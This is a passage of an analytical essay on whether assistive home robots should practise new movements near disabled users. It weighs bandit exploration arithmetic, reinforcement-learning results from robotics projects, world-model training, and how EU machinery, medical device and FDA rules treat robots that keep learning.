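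Some tasks can be split in the same way. A feeding arm could learn to pick up banana slices while the user was out, if someone left some on the plate. It would need her there to learn how close to bring the fork to her mouth and how long to wait while she chews.

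## What is lost when a home robot may not explore

When a robot cannot do all its practice in an empty home, the simplest way to protect its user is to forbid practice altogether. The loss is easiest to see with a feeding arm that has two ways to pick up a slice of banana.

Movement A works 60% of the time and movement B 90%, but the robot's estimate for B, which comes from other foods, is only 50%. A robot that always uses the movement with the higher estimate never tries B, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Over 90 bites a day, A fails 36 times and B would fail 9 times, so the robot has 27 avoidable failures every day.

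Now suppose B works only 30% of the time. Trying it 20 times would cause 20 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 6 extra failures, a one-time loss. Twenty trials are nearly always enough to tell the two cases apart, since B would succeed about 18 times if it were good and about 6 times if it were bad.

The robot cannot know beforehand whether B is good or bad. If 90% and 30% are the only possibilities, an estimate of 50% means a one-in-three chance that B works 90% of the time (⅓ × 90 + ⅔ × 30 = 50). On average, the 20 trials then cause 20 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 2 extra failures, but learning whether B is good prevents 27/3 = 9 failures a day from then on, which more than makes up for the extra failures on the first day.

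The user would mostly notice that eating takes longer with A. To get 90 pieces of food onto the fork, the robot needs 90/0.6 = 150 attempts with A and 90/0.9 = 100 with B. At 90 seconds per attempt, the pace in Gordon's study with users, the extra 50 attempts take 75 minutes a day. Each extra attempt also moves a fork close to someone who cannot move away, so refusing to explore carries some physical risk too.

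### Missed bites and injuries

This argument depends on failures being missed bites and not injuries. Suppose B works 90% of the time but jabs the user's hand once in 1,000 attempts. The robot would have a 98% chance of completing 20 trials without a jab, and it would then adopt B. At 90 attempts a day, it would jab her about once every 11 days.

The robot can learn B's success rate quickly from the trials because successes are common, but by the rule of three it learns almost nothing about rare harm. The case for exploring is therefore strong when someone has already established by other means that every option is safe, as engineers could for a short list of fork movements, but much weaker for a new, untested way of pulling a drawer.

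### When variety does the exploring

A robot that is forbidden to explore could still be allowed to learn. Unlike a frozen policy, the greedy learner from the feeding experiments updates its ratings after every result. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that a greedy learner can sometimes do as well as one that explores deliberately, because the situations it meets vary enough to make it try every option.

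In their model, option i earns an average reward of xᵀβᵢ. The list x describes the situation, for example how firm and how thick a slice is, and βᵢ gives the weight of each feature for that option. The learner estimates the weights from its own results. The proof needs a condition called covariate diversity:

smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1(xᵀu ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀ > 0, for every u

Here u can stand for the difference between the estimated weights of two options, and 1(xᵀu ≥ 0) equals 1 in situations where one option looks at least as good as the other. The condition requires that, whatever the current estimates are, each option looks better in a fair share of situations, and that those situations vary enough to determine every weight.

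Suppose the features measure how much firmer and thicker a slice is than average, and soft, thick slices are as common as firm, thin ones. Every number in x changes sign between a firm, thin slice and its soft, thick opposite, so if the robot rates A above B on the first, it rates B above A by the same amount on the second. It therefore tries both movements without ever choosing the one it rates worse.

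With two options and enough variety, expected regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is the slowest growth any method can achieve in this setting. But the banana example does not meet the variety condition, because A's estimated lead of 10 percentage points is the same for every slice. The theorem excludes such a fixed lead (an intercept, in statistical terms) because it can make A look better everywhere. A stuck drawer has the same problem, since it changes little from one morning to the next.

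With more than two options or too little variety, a greedy learner is not guaranteed to succeed. A few unlucky early results can make it stop choosing a good option, which Bastani and colleagues call "dropping a good arm". The risk is smaller when results are less noisy, there are fewer options, and the learner starts with more attempts at each. This fits the case of the robot feeding arm, which had six movements and whose greedy learner did poorly on banana after training on other foods.

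Greedy learning may still work more often than the theorem guarantees. Bastani and colleagues cite a test by Bietti and colleagues (2018) on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400. Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First, which starts greedy and keeps checking whether each option has received enough varied data. If an option has not, the program switches to a method that explores, or the person in charge can drop that option.

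This would suit a home well because the robot could learn greedily from ordinary meals and ask the user before deliberately trying a movement it rated as worse. Forbidding unapproved exploration would then sacrifice much less than freezing the policy would.

### What practice added to three robots

The banana figures are invented, so they show only how a loss could arise. Researchers can measure a real loss by comparing a policy before and after it practices on a physical robot. Three projects from the past 13 months allow this comparison. All start from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

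Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Two-armed robots practised folding laundry, making espresso on a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and, on some tasks, took over to correct mistakes. A second network learned to predict how many steps the robot still needed to finish, and the program used its predictions to score each action:

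advantage = predicted steps left before − predicted steps left after − steps taken

If the prediction falls from 400 to 330 over 50 steps, the advantage is 400 − 330 − 50 = 20, meaning the robot progressed 20 steps more than predicted. For most tasks, the program labelled roughly the best 40% of the robot's actions as positive. It then retrained the policy on all the data with these labels and ran it with the label set to "positive". A failed attempt counts as a very large number of steps, so harm counts toward the score only if it makes a person label the attempt a failure, as spilling the coffee did.

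On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Practice with T-shirts and shorts took two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so a round took at most about 17 hours of robot time. Practice with boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with human corrections. Output fell after the first round but ended at twice its starting level.

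Amin and colleagues describe their method's exploration as "largely greedy". The method relied on the randomness already in the policy and on people stepping in to show the robots something new. The robots made large gains without seeking out actions they rated as poor.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, restrict the learner much more tightly. Their method, PARTS, keeps the original policy frozen and lets RL add small corrections only in the steps where it often fails:

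command = frozen policy's action + limit × mask × correction

The mask contains a 1 for each part of the action that the learner may change and a 0 for the rest. When the robot sorted LEGO bricks, the learner could change only how far the gripper opened, by at most 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and not the arm's path. If the frozen policy sets the opening at 0.45 and the learner's correction is −0.6, the command is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is a tighter grip.

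People identified the difficult steps, set the limits, gave a few demonstrations and reset the scene when the robot could not. They also checked the success labels when the robot put earbuds into a charging case, because a loose earbud could easily look seated on camera. Nobody corrected the robot's movements during practice. Coding agents wrote the programs that switched the corrections on and evaluated the results.

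The third project comes from Humanoid, a London company that builds robots for factories and warehouses. Its *KinetIQ Ascend* describes RL running around the clock on two-armed robots, which fed steel rings to a machine, handed items to a person and lifted plastic totes. The robots started from policies learned from human demonstrations. The Robot Report covered the launch in early July in *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026).

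| Task | Method | Practice on the robot | Frozen policy | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cable from one router to another | PARTS | 29 minutes | 50% success | 95% success |
| Sorting LEGO bricks | PARTS | 17 minutes | 54% of bricks sorted | 82% of bricks sorted |
| Handing over a bottle | KinetIQ Ascend | about 3 days | 80% success | 98% success |
| Lifting a tote | KinetIQ Ascend | about 4 days | 78% success | 99% success |
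| Feeding rings to a machine | KinetIQ Ascend | about 5 days | 291 rings an hour | 412 rings an hour |

The minutes for PARTS exclude resets and pauses for computing. PARTS also quadrupled success on the earbuds, apparently from 10% to 40%, so the robot still failed more often than it succeeded. Each PARTS figure comes from only 20 test episodes, but the gap between 10 and 19 successes on the cable task is too large to attribute to chance.

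If the woman in the wheelchair asks for 30 things a day, a robot with an 80% success rate fails six times a day, while one with a 98% success rate fails about four times a week. A frozen policy that stayed at 80% would therefore be a serious loss to her.

### Reading the gains with care

A robot can seem to improve because its surroundings have become easier. Humanoid checks for this by running the frozen policy in about 10% of episodes throughout practice. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy's reward rose just as much, so practice had added nothing. A company that wants to justify practice in homes should make the same comparison.

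Practice can also make a policy worse. On the cable task, Su and colleagues gave a rival method, EXPO-FT, the same amount of robot time. EXPO-FT also learned corrections, but it kept retraining the original policy as well, and its success rate fell from 50% to 20%. The test was harsh because the researchers left out the human corrections that EXPO-FT normally uses. Even so, the result is another reason for a home robot to keep its old policy until the new one passes a set of tests.

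Part of each gain is speed, which is less desirable near a person. After practice, the PARTS robot finished the cable task in 20 seconds instead of 36, counting only successful attempts. Humanoid deliberately raised the speed of its ring-feeding robot to 1.5 times the original. An arm moving 1.5 times as fast has 2.25 times the kinetic energy. A home robot should keep its speed limit during practice and aim to reduce failures instead.

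Humanoid acknowledges that exploration makes its robots try some damaging actions. When the force at the wrist exceeds a threshold, the program stops the arm and replays its recent commands in reverse. This would be better for a trapped hand than just stopping, as long as the way back was clear. But the threshold is meant to protect the robot, and a force that is safe for a steel joint may break a finger. The person who takes the bottle is also standing and can step back.

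None of this practice took place in a home. Su and colleagues used robot workstations, and Humanoid used its own set-ups for industrial and service tasks. Amin and colleagues ran the practice at their own site, except for the work with boxes, which their robot practised in a factory. Their robot did fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption, but only after its practice had ended.

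The gains from practice overstate the value of practicing in the home, because a company can do the practice itself and deliver the improved policy frozen. Under a ban on home practice, the user loses only the part of the gain that depends on her own home and body.

The size of that part depends on how well practice with one object carries over to others. Humanoid's robot practised handovers only with water bottles, yet its output also rose by 40% with snack cans and by 13% with small soft bags. The gain with bags was smaller partly because the original policy already handled them well, but Humanoid also says that bags need a grasp the robot never practised.

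Of these tasks, the LEGO one most resembles a mismatch that a user might meet at home. The original policy had learned from 500 demonstrations with larger bricks, so the gripper often did not close far enough to hold the smaller ones. Seventeen minutes of practice fixed much of the problem. A user with unusually thin cutlery could have the same trouble, and if her robot could not keep learning, she would have it at every meal until the company noticed and sent an update.

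### Practising in a world model

If the robot could practise in a world model instead, it might adapt without moving near anyone. *SafeDojo* (2026), from Peking University and other institutions, trains a policy in this way and estimates danger separately from progress. Each round of practice goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes 16 different attempts from the same starting image, in blocks of eight small movements.
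2. The world model, adapted from a video generator, predicts the camera images that would follow each block. It then continues from its own last prediction.
3. One network scores the progress visible in each predicted image.
4. Another network estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step, from the world model's internal state and the proposed movements.
5. Training makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

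The danger score of an attempt is the average over its 16 most dangerous steps. Suppose an attempt has 160 steps, of which 16 have an 80% chance of contact and the rest have none. Averaging over all the steps would give only 8%, but the danger score is 80%.

The program measures progress and danger relative to the other 15 attempts, in standard deviations, and combines them:

score = progress − λ × danger

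λ is an adjustable price, as in constrained RL, and the limit on the average danger score is 0.2. Suppose a quick reach past a vase scores 1.0 for progress and 1.5 for danger, while a slower detour scores 0.5 and −1.0. At λ = 0.2, both have a combined score of 0.7. At λ = 0.4, the reach drops to 0.4 and the detour rises to 0.9, so training favours the detour.

The program learned about danger in simulation, where half of the 1,500 attempts for each group of four tasks included a collision. To adapt it to a physical robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The program could therefore learn to avoid obstacles without the real arm having to hit anything, which is the method's great attraction for a home.

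In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target, the policy completed 53% of attempts without touching an obstacle, up from 39% before its imagined practice. The best alternative completed 45%. When the obstacles stood in the arm's path, an arrangement absent from training, the policy improved from 43.4% to 49.6%, about the same as the best alternative's 49.5%.

On physical Franka arms, the policy completed an average of 76% of attempts across five tasks, and 70% without contact. In the other 6%, the arm completed the task but hit something, and some failed attempts may also have included collisions. Both averages were the best among the methods tested, though *SafeDojo* advises caution because there were few trials. These results would justify further work with boxes and vases, but an arm beside a person would still need a shield and force limits.

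The danger estimates are also coarse. The training labels record only whether the arm touched an obstacle, so a light brush and a hard blow count the same. The program also does not learn to keep the arm away from obstacles when it predicts no contact. *SafeDojo* lists both as limitations, along with prediction errors that can build up from one block of movements to the next.

Such errors do more harm in training than in ordinary prediction, because a policy can learn to exploit them. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, warns that this inflates the estimated rewards. Suppose a program simulates 1,000 ways of pulling a drawer, each of which really works half the time, and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The pull with the highest estimate will appear to work about 82% of the time, although it is no better than the others. The review concludes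 that world models are useful for comparing candidate policies and predicting risks, but cannot replace physical measurements or independent safety mechanisms.

### What imagined practice cannot find out

Even a perfect video generator could not determine from a picture why the user's drawer sticks. The wood may have swollen, or a wooden spoon may have jammed behind the front panel. Twisting the drawer to the left might free it in the first case and break it in the second. If the model assigns equal probability to the two causes, simulating a million pulls won't change that, because simulated pulls add no information about the real drawer.

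A model trained on other people also does not contain the timing of her spasms, the stiffness of her elbow or the route of her ventilator hose under the blanket. Some of these details change from day to day, so a model that was accurate last month may be wrong today.

The robot could get the missing data without exploring. It records forces whenever it opens the drawer in the ordinary way, and a carer could open the drawer once while the cameras record. The Michigan prosthesis study is encouraging because its simulator needed only three minutes of each man's ordinary walking. But a home user, like those men, would eventually have to be present when the robot tried what it had learned.

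Ordinary data also have the gap described in the two-movement example, where a robot that only pulls straight collects good data about straight pulls and almost none about twists. Someone has to supply the first twist. If the carer does it by hand, the user takes little risk, but the robot learns only what somebody has thought to show it.

### Who bears the costs

If the robot's behaviour stays fixed and it keeps failing, the user waits or calls someone. Suppose a carer needs ten minutes to put each failure right. Six failures a day then take an hour of the carer's time each day, and four a week take 40 minutes a week. A user who lives alone may have to wait until the next visit. The wait can also harm her physically if she needs a drink, or help to change position before her skin breaks down.

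If the robot practises near its user, she bears the risk of injury, while the benefit may go partly to others. Bastani and colleagues note that in medicine it may be unethical to give a patient anything but the treatment that currently looks best for them, even though trying another would help later patients. Practice on the user's own drawer is easier to defend because she is the one who will use it for years. The defence weakens if the company pools the data, because every customer then gains from a risk that one user took. Humanoid plans to have its robots keep learning at customers' sites and to train its next models on the data they collect, and a home robot company could do the same.

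The company's costs could lead it to restrict exploration or to encourage it. An injury may bring a lawsuit and a recall, while an hour the user spends waiting costs the company nothing, so it may stop the robot from exploring even where the user would accept a small risk for more independence. But practice in customers' homes is cheaper than building test kitchens, and Tau already charges its cleaning customers less in return for using their homes for training.

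The risk may still be unfair even if the user consents to it. The most severely impaired people in Gordon's study tolerated the most failures, and someone may likewise agree to risky practice only because the alternative is to wait for a carer. The woman in the wheelchair can't fetch her own socks when the robot fails or leave the room when it practises, so she has more to lose than most users whether or not the robot is allowed to practise.

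## What European machinery law allows a learning robot to do

In the European Union, a company and its customer cannot settle between themselves whether practice at her drawer is worth the risk, because a robot on sale there must meet safety requirements that the buyer cannot waive. For most robots, these will come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that has no rules for machines that learn.

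According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, lawmakers changed the date once, from 14 to 20 January, because they had miscalculated it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, does not change the date or the rules on learning. It takes machinery out of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and directs the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

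The regulation exempts research machines only for temporary use in laboratories, so a university that installs a prototype in someone's bedroom cannot rely on that exemption. It also exempts household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example. The regulation does not define a household appliance, so the maker of a humanoid that folds laundry could try to claim this exemption. The claim would be harder to make for a robot arm built to work beside a disabled person.

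### Three rules for an arm that practises

Under point 1.2.1 of Annex III, which sets the safety requirements for control systems, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" may not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Suppose the manufacturer defines the task as pulling drawers open and the space as a box in front of the chest of drawers. The arm may then vary its grip, speed and force inside the box, but it may not try the twist to the left. If the manufacturer defines the task as opening drawers by any means, the arm may twist, but it may also lever off the front panel. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's evolving behaviour, so with a broader task the manufacturer has more hazards to address before the sale.

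Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and frequently change their minds. He leaves this problem to future standards. The rule does not protect anyone inside whatever space the manufacturer defines for the robot, and parts of the user's body, such as the knees, may well be there.

Under the second rule, it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe. The regulation does not specify who should be able to do this. For the drawer arm, correction would require at least a way to stop it and a way to restore its previous policy. If the arm has learned to yank the handle, it will do so again after being stopped unless its policy is changed.

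The manufacturer must adapt the controls to the foreseeable characteristics of their operators, so an arm for someone with paralysed hands needs something like a chin switch or voice control. The regulation treats an emergency stop as a backup to other protection. It also allows the stop to trigger a protective movement where necessary, such as lifting the gripper off a trapped wrist so that the arm doesn't stop while still pressing on it.

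The third rule requires the manufacturer to prevent a machine or its operator from changing settings or rules, including during a "learning phase", if the changes could lead to a hazardous situation. This applies to all machinery, whether or not its behaviour is self-evolving.

One passage of point 1.2.1 mentions the ban on hazardous changes to settings alongside the limits of safety functions, such as a cap on force. On a narrow reading, the arm may change its policy freely as long as it leaves those limits alone. A later passage repeats the ban without mentioning safety functions. The adjustable numbers in a policy are arguably settings too, so on a wider reading the arm may not make any update that could injure someone.

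The same design would largely satisfy both readings: a separate program enforces the safety limits, and the learner cannot alter it. If the force cap is 20 newtons and a pull of 12 fails, the arm may try 15 or 18. Neither the arm nor a carer may raise the cap to 25 if that could hurt someone. Beckers (2025), in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, similarly suggests using AI for assistance functions that do not formally count towards reducing risk, because it is still difficult to prove rigorously that AI is safe.

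As described earlier, AutoSERL switches off its own corrections once the arm performs well, and Held and colleagues raise the torque limit as the robot proves reliable. Under this rule, a manufacturer that used either method near a person would have to show that the robot was still safe at the loosest setting it could reach.

Point 1.2.1 also requires that nothing the machine holds may fall. No gripper can guarantee that, but where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. This exception is unlikely to excuse a drop caused by exploration if the robot would have held on to the object under a frozen policy.

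In self-evolving machines, safety software must record data about its decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data are kept for a year. If the arm bruised its user, the record might help explain why the shield let it move. But the regulation's only stated purpose for the record is to show an authority that the machine complies. Mahler warns that getting access to the data for other purposes, such as establishing blame for an accident, could be difficult.

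### A warning to someone who cannot leave

Under point 1.2.2, either the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone before the machine starts, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must first give a warning, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start.

The woman in the wheelchair is in the danger zone whenever the arm can reach her. The operator can therefore never confirm that the zone is empty, and a system that waited for her to leave would never let the arm start. The remaining option is to warn her before the arm starts. Since she cannot leave, the arm can comply only if she can stop it from starting.

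A robot arm might announce that it is about to practise, wait ten seconds and begin unless the resident says no. This protects her only if she is awake, hears the announcement and can speak in time. Waiting for a yes would be safer, because the arm would stay still if she did not answer.

For mobile machinery, a later provision requires this warning only when the machine reverses. That makes sense for a forklift with a driver, but a wheeled home robot might therefore not have to give the warning before it moves its arm.

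### Supervision in an empty home

Point 3.2.4 affects how a robot may practice while the user is away. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant involvement. A wheeled robot could be covered, but an arm fixed to a kitchen counter would not be. "Where relevant", such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets someone monitor it remotely and stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must be unable to operate when this function is not active.

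A wheeled robot that practised opening the drawer while its user was out would therefore probably have to stop if its internet connection failed. The supervisor would not need to watch constantly, because the regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance". One person might look after several homes if alerts arrived in time. But the supervisor could not use this function to guide the arm through a difficult pull, and could give commands only while they could see the working area, which would require cameras in an empty home.

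Mahler notes that the regulation does not specify when supervision is necessary or how a company should organize it. A company could argue that supervision is not relevant to a robot that practises behind a locked door. That argument is more plausible if the robot is practising with a drawer than with a toaster. Autonomous mobile machines must also either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, and must do both if the risk assessment requires it.

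### What counts as self-evolving

The rules on movement space and correction apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation does not define. A robot arm that changes its policy in the home clearly has such behaviour. The dispute is over whether the term also covers robots that learned before they were sold and then stopped.

Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that these count too, including robots trained by RL whose policy is now frozen, because learned behaviour is complex and hard to predict whether or not the learning continues. Mahler cites a recital that gives this view some support. The recital lists dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as reasons for stricter rules, and a frozen neural network can have all four.

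The narrower reading fits the wording better because a frozen policy does not evolve. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which would be an odd requirement if that behaviour stayed the same. DGUV distinguishes systems that stop learning from those that continue during use, and under its test principles, continuous learning must not have a dangerous effect on safety functions. Intertek has a commercial interest in the broader reading because it sells AI assurance services.

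The answer affects who must assess the robot, because an outside body has to assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform safety functions. If the learned policy only opens drawers and a conventional program enforces the limits, the arm doesn't need an outside assessment under either reading. If the shield uses a pre-trained network to find the user's hands in camera images, the arm would need one under Intertek's reading but not under the narrower one.

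Even on the narrower reading, the manufacturer might need an outside assessment, because devices that detect people are on a second list of higher-risk products. In the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials said that products on this list must have such an assessment if the official standards do not fully cover them.

Official guidance does not yet settle what a learning robot may do. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four chapters of its own guide in November 2026. These chapters explain two parts of point 1.2.1, neither about learning, and the drafting group has not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding in any case, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

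### When the arm is a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies to products whose manufacturer intends them for a medical purpose, which includes compensating for an injury or disability. A robot arm sold to do what a paralysed person's own arms cannot is therefore a medical device, and so is a powered knee. A humanoid sold for household chores is not, even if a disabled person buys it. Two companies could sell nearly identical arms under different laws if they stated different purposes for them.

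A robot classed as a medical device is still subject to machinery requirements. More specific EU law overrides the Machinery Regulation, but only for the risks that law covers. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device that is also machinery must meet the machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than the regulation's own. This rule refers to the 2006 machinery directive, but from January 2027 the reference will point to the Machinery Regulation.

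European machinery law limits a learning robot to a defined task and movement space and bans hazardous changes during learning. These rules probably still apply to a medical robot arm, because medical device law's requirements for software and moving parts are less specific.

A medical arm may also come under the full AI Act, if the rules for its risk class require an outside assessment. Under the act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper about AI in lending, explains that changes a system makes as it continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The Machinery Regulation similarly limits the term to changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.

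It is less clear whether a company can plan for continuous learning in this way. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that EU assessments examine a system at one point in time, and leaves open whether gradual drift can count as a series of changes the company specified in advance. An arm that changes its policy slightly after every pull of the drawer raises the same difficulty.

### Approving changes in advance

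In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes the FDA's April 2023 draft recommendations for these plans. The agency issued final guidance in December 2024. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) considers such plans decisive for medical AI that keeps learning, because regulators designed the approval process for products that stay the same.

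A plan for the Power Knee would be fairly simple to write, since the learner controls only four settings with fixed ranges. A plan for the drawer arm could look like this:

1. The arm may change only its grip height, speed and pulling force, each within a range that engineers have tested.
2. After every 100 episodes, the program retrains the policy and tries it in 20 test pulls while the user is out of reach.
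3. The arm keeps the new policy if it opens the drawer at least as often as before and stays within every limit. Otherwise it returns to the old one.

The FDA's guidance allows for changes that software makes automatically and that differ between devices. In principle, a plan could therefore cover learning in a user's home. But 20 harmless pulls could not show that the new policy was safe, so the evidence for safety would have to come mainly from the fixed limits.

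A plan also governs which policy the arm may use next, but exploration happens earlier. When the arm tries an uncertain pull to collect data for that policy, it could hurt the user before there is a new policy to test. The manufacturer would therefore have to present exploration as part of the original device's normal behaviour and show that it was safe from the first day.

Medical device companies have generally avoided the problem. In *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (2024), an interviewee describes stopping machine learning at "a very, very definite point" before approval. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) finds that robot safety standards still offer no clear way to recertify a machine whose behaviour keeps changing. It adds that it is unclear who is responsible for harm from such behaviour.

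### Whether the user may accept the risk

Consent plays a small role under the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer must first eliminate hazards or minimize risks through design, then add protection against the remaining risks, and only then warn users about any that are left. If a force cap would prevent an injury, the manufacturer cannot leave it out and have the user sign a consent form instead. Authorities can also order the manufacturer to withdraw a robot that meets every requirement but still endangers people, even if its owners are satisfied with it.

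Within those limits, the user can still decide whether to buy a robot that learns, whether to let it practise, and when and where. A private individual who substantially modifies her own machine for her own use does not take on a manufacturer's duties, so she could have a friend help her remove the force cap that the company must include when it sells her the arm.

Research ethics review gives consent a larger role. An ethics committee can let researchers expose people to a risk that nobody has fully measured if the likely benefits justify the risk and the researchers keep it as low as they can. Participants must understand the risk, agree to it freely and be able to withdraw. The men in the Power Knee study took part on these terms.

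EU medical device law allows similar studies before a device goes on sale. The device must meet the usual safety requirements except on the points under investigation, where the researchers must take every precaution. This is probably the most realistic legal way to run a first trial in which a robot practises beside someone who cannot move away. But approval would cover only the study, and a customer who later lived with the robot for years would not have researchers watching for problems and ready to stop it.

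Many disabled people object to others deciding which risks they may take. In 1972, the American disability advocate Robert Perske called the freedom to take ordinary risks "the dignity of risk". The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the EU has joined, lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its principles. The Machinery Regulation permits chainsaws that meet safety requirements, and anyone can buy one. It seems hard to justify denying a disabled woman a learning arm that could let her dress without a carer, if its risks are smaller than a chainsaw's.

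But someone can stop using a chainsaw and still eat, while a person who depends on a robot arm for food and drink may feel unable to refuse whatever its maker proposes. Refusing becomes even harder if the company improves only the robots that practise, or charges more for one that does not. She might then sign because she needs the arm rather than because she judges the risk acceptable.

Because she depends on the arm, she should keep the choice and be able to make it under better conditions. The arm should work acceptably with practice switched off, and she should be able to change her mind without losing help. The company can tell her how hard and how fast the arm may move and how often its limits might fail, though nobody can tell her what an untried twist will do to the drawer. She can give informed consent to those limits without foreseeing each movement. Her consent does not cover a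 carer or a visiting child, so the limits must protect them as well.
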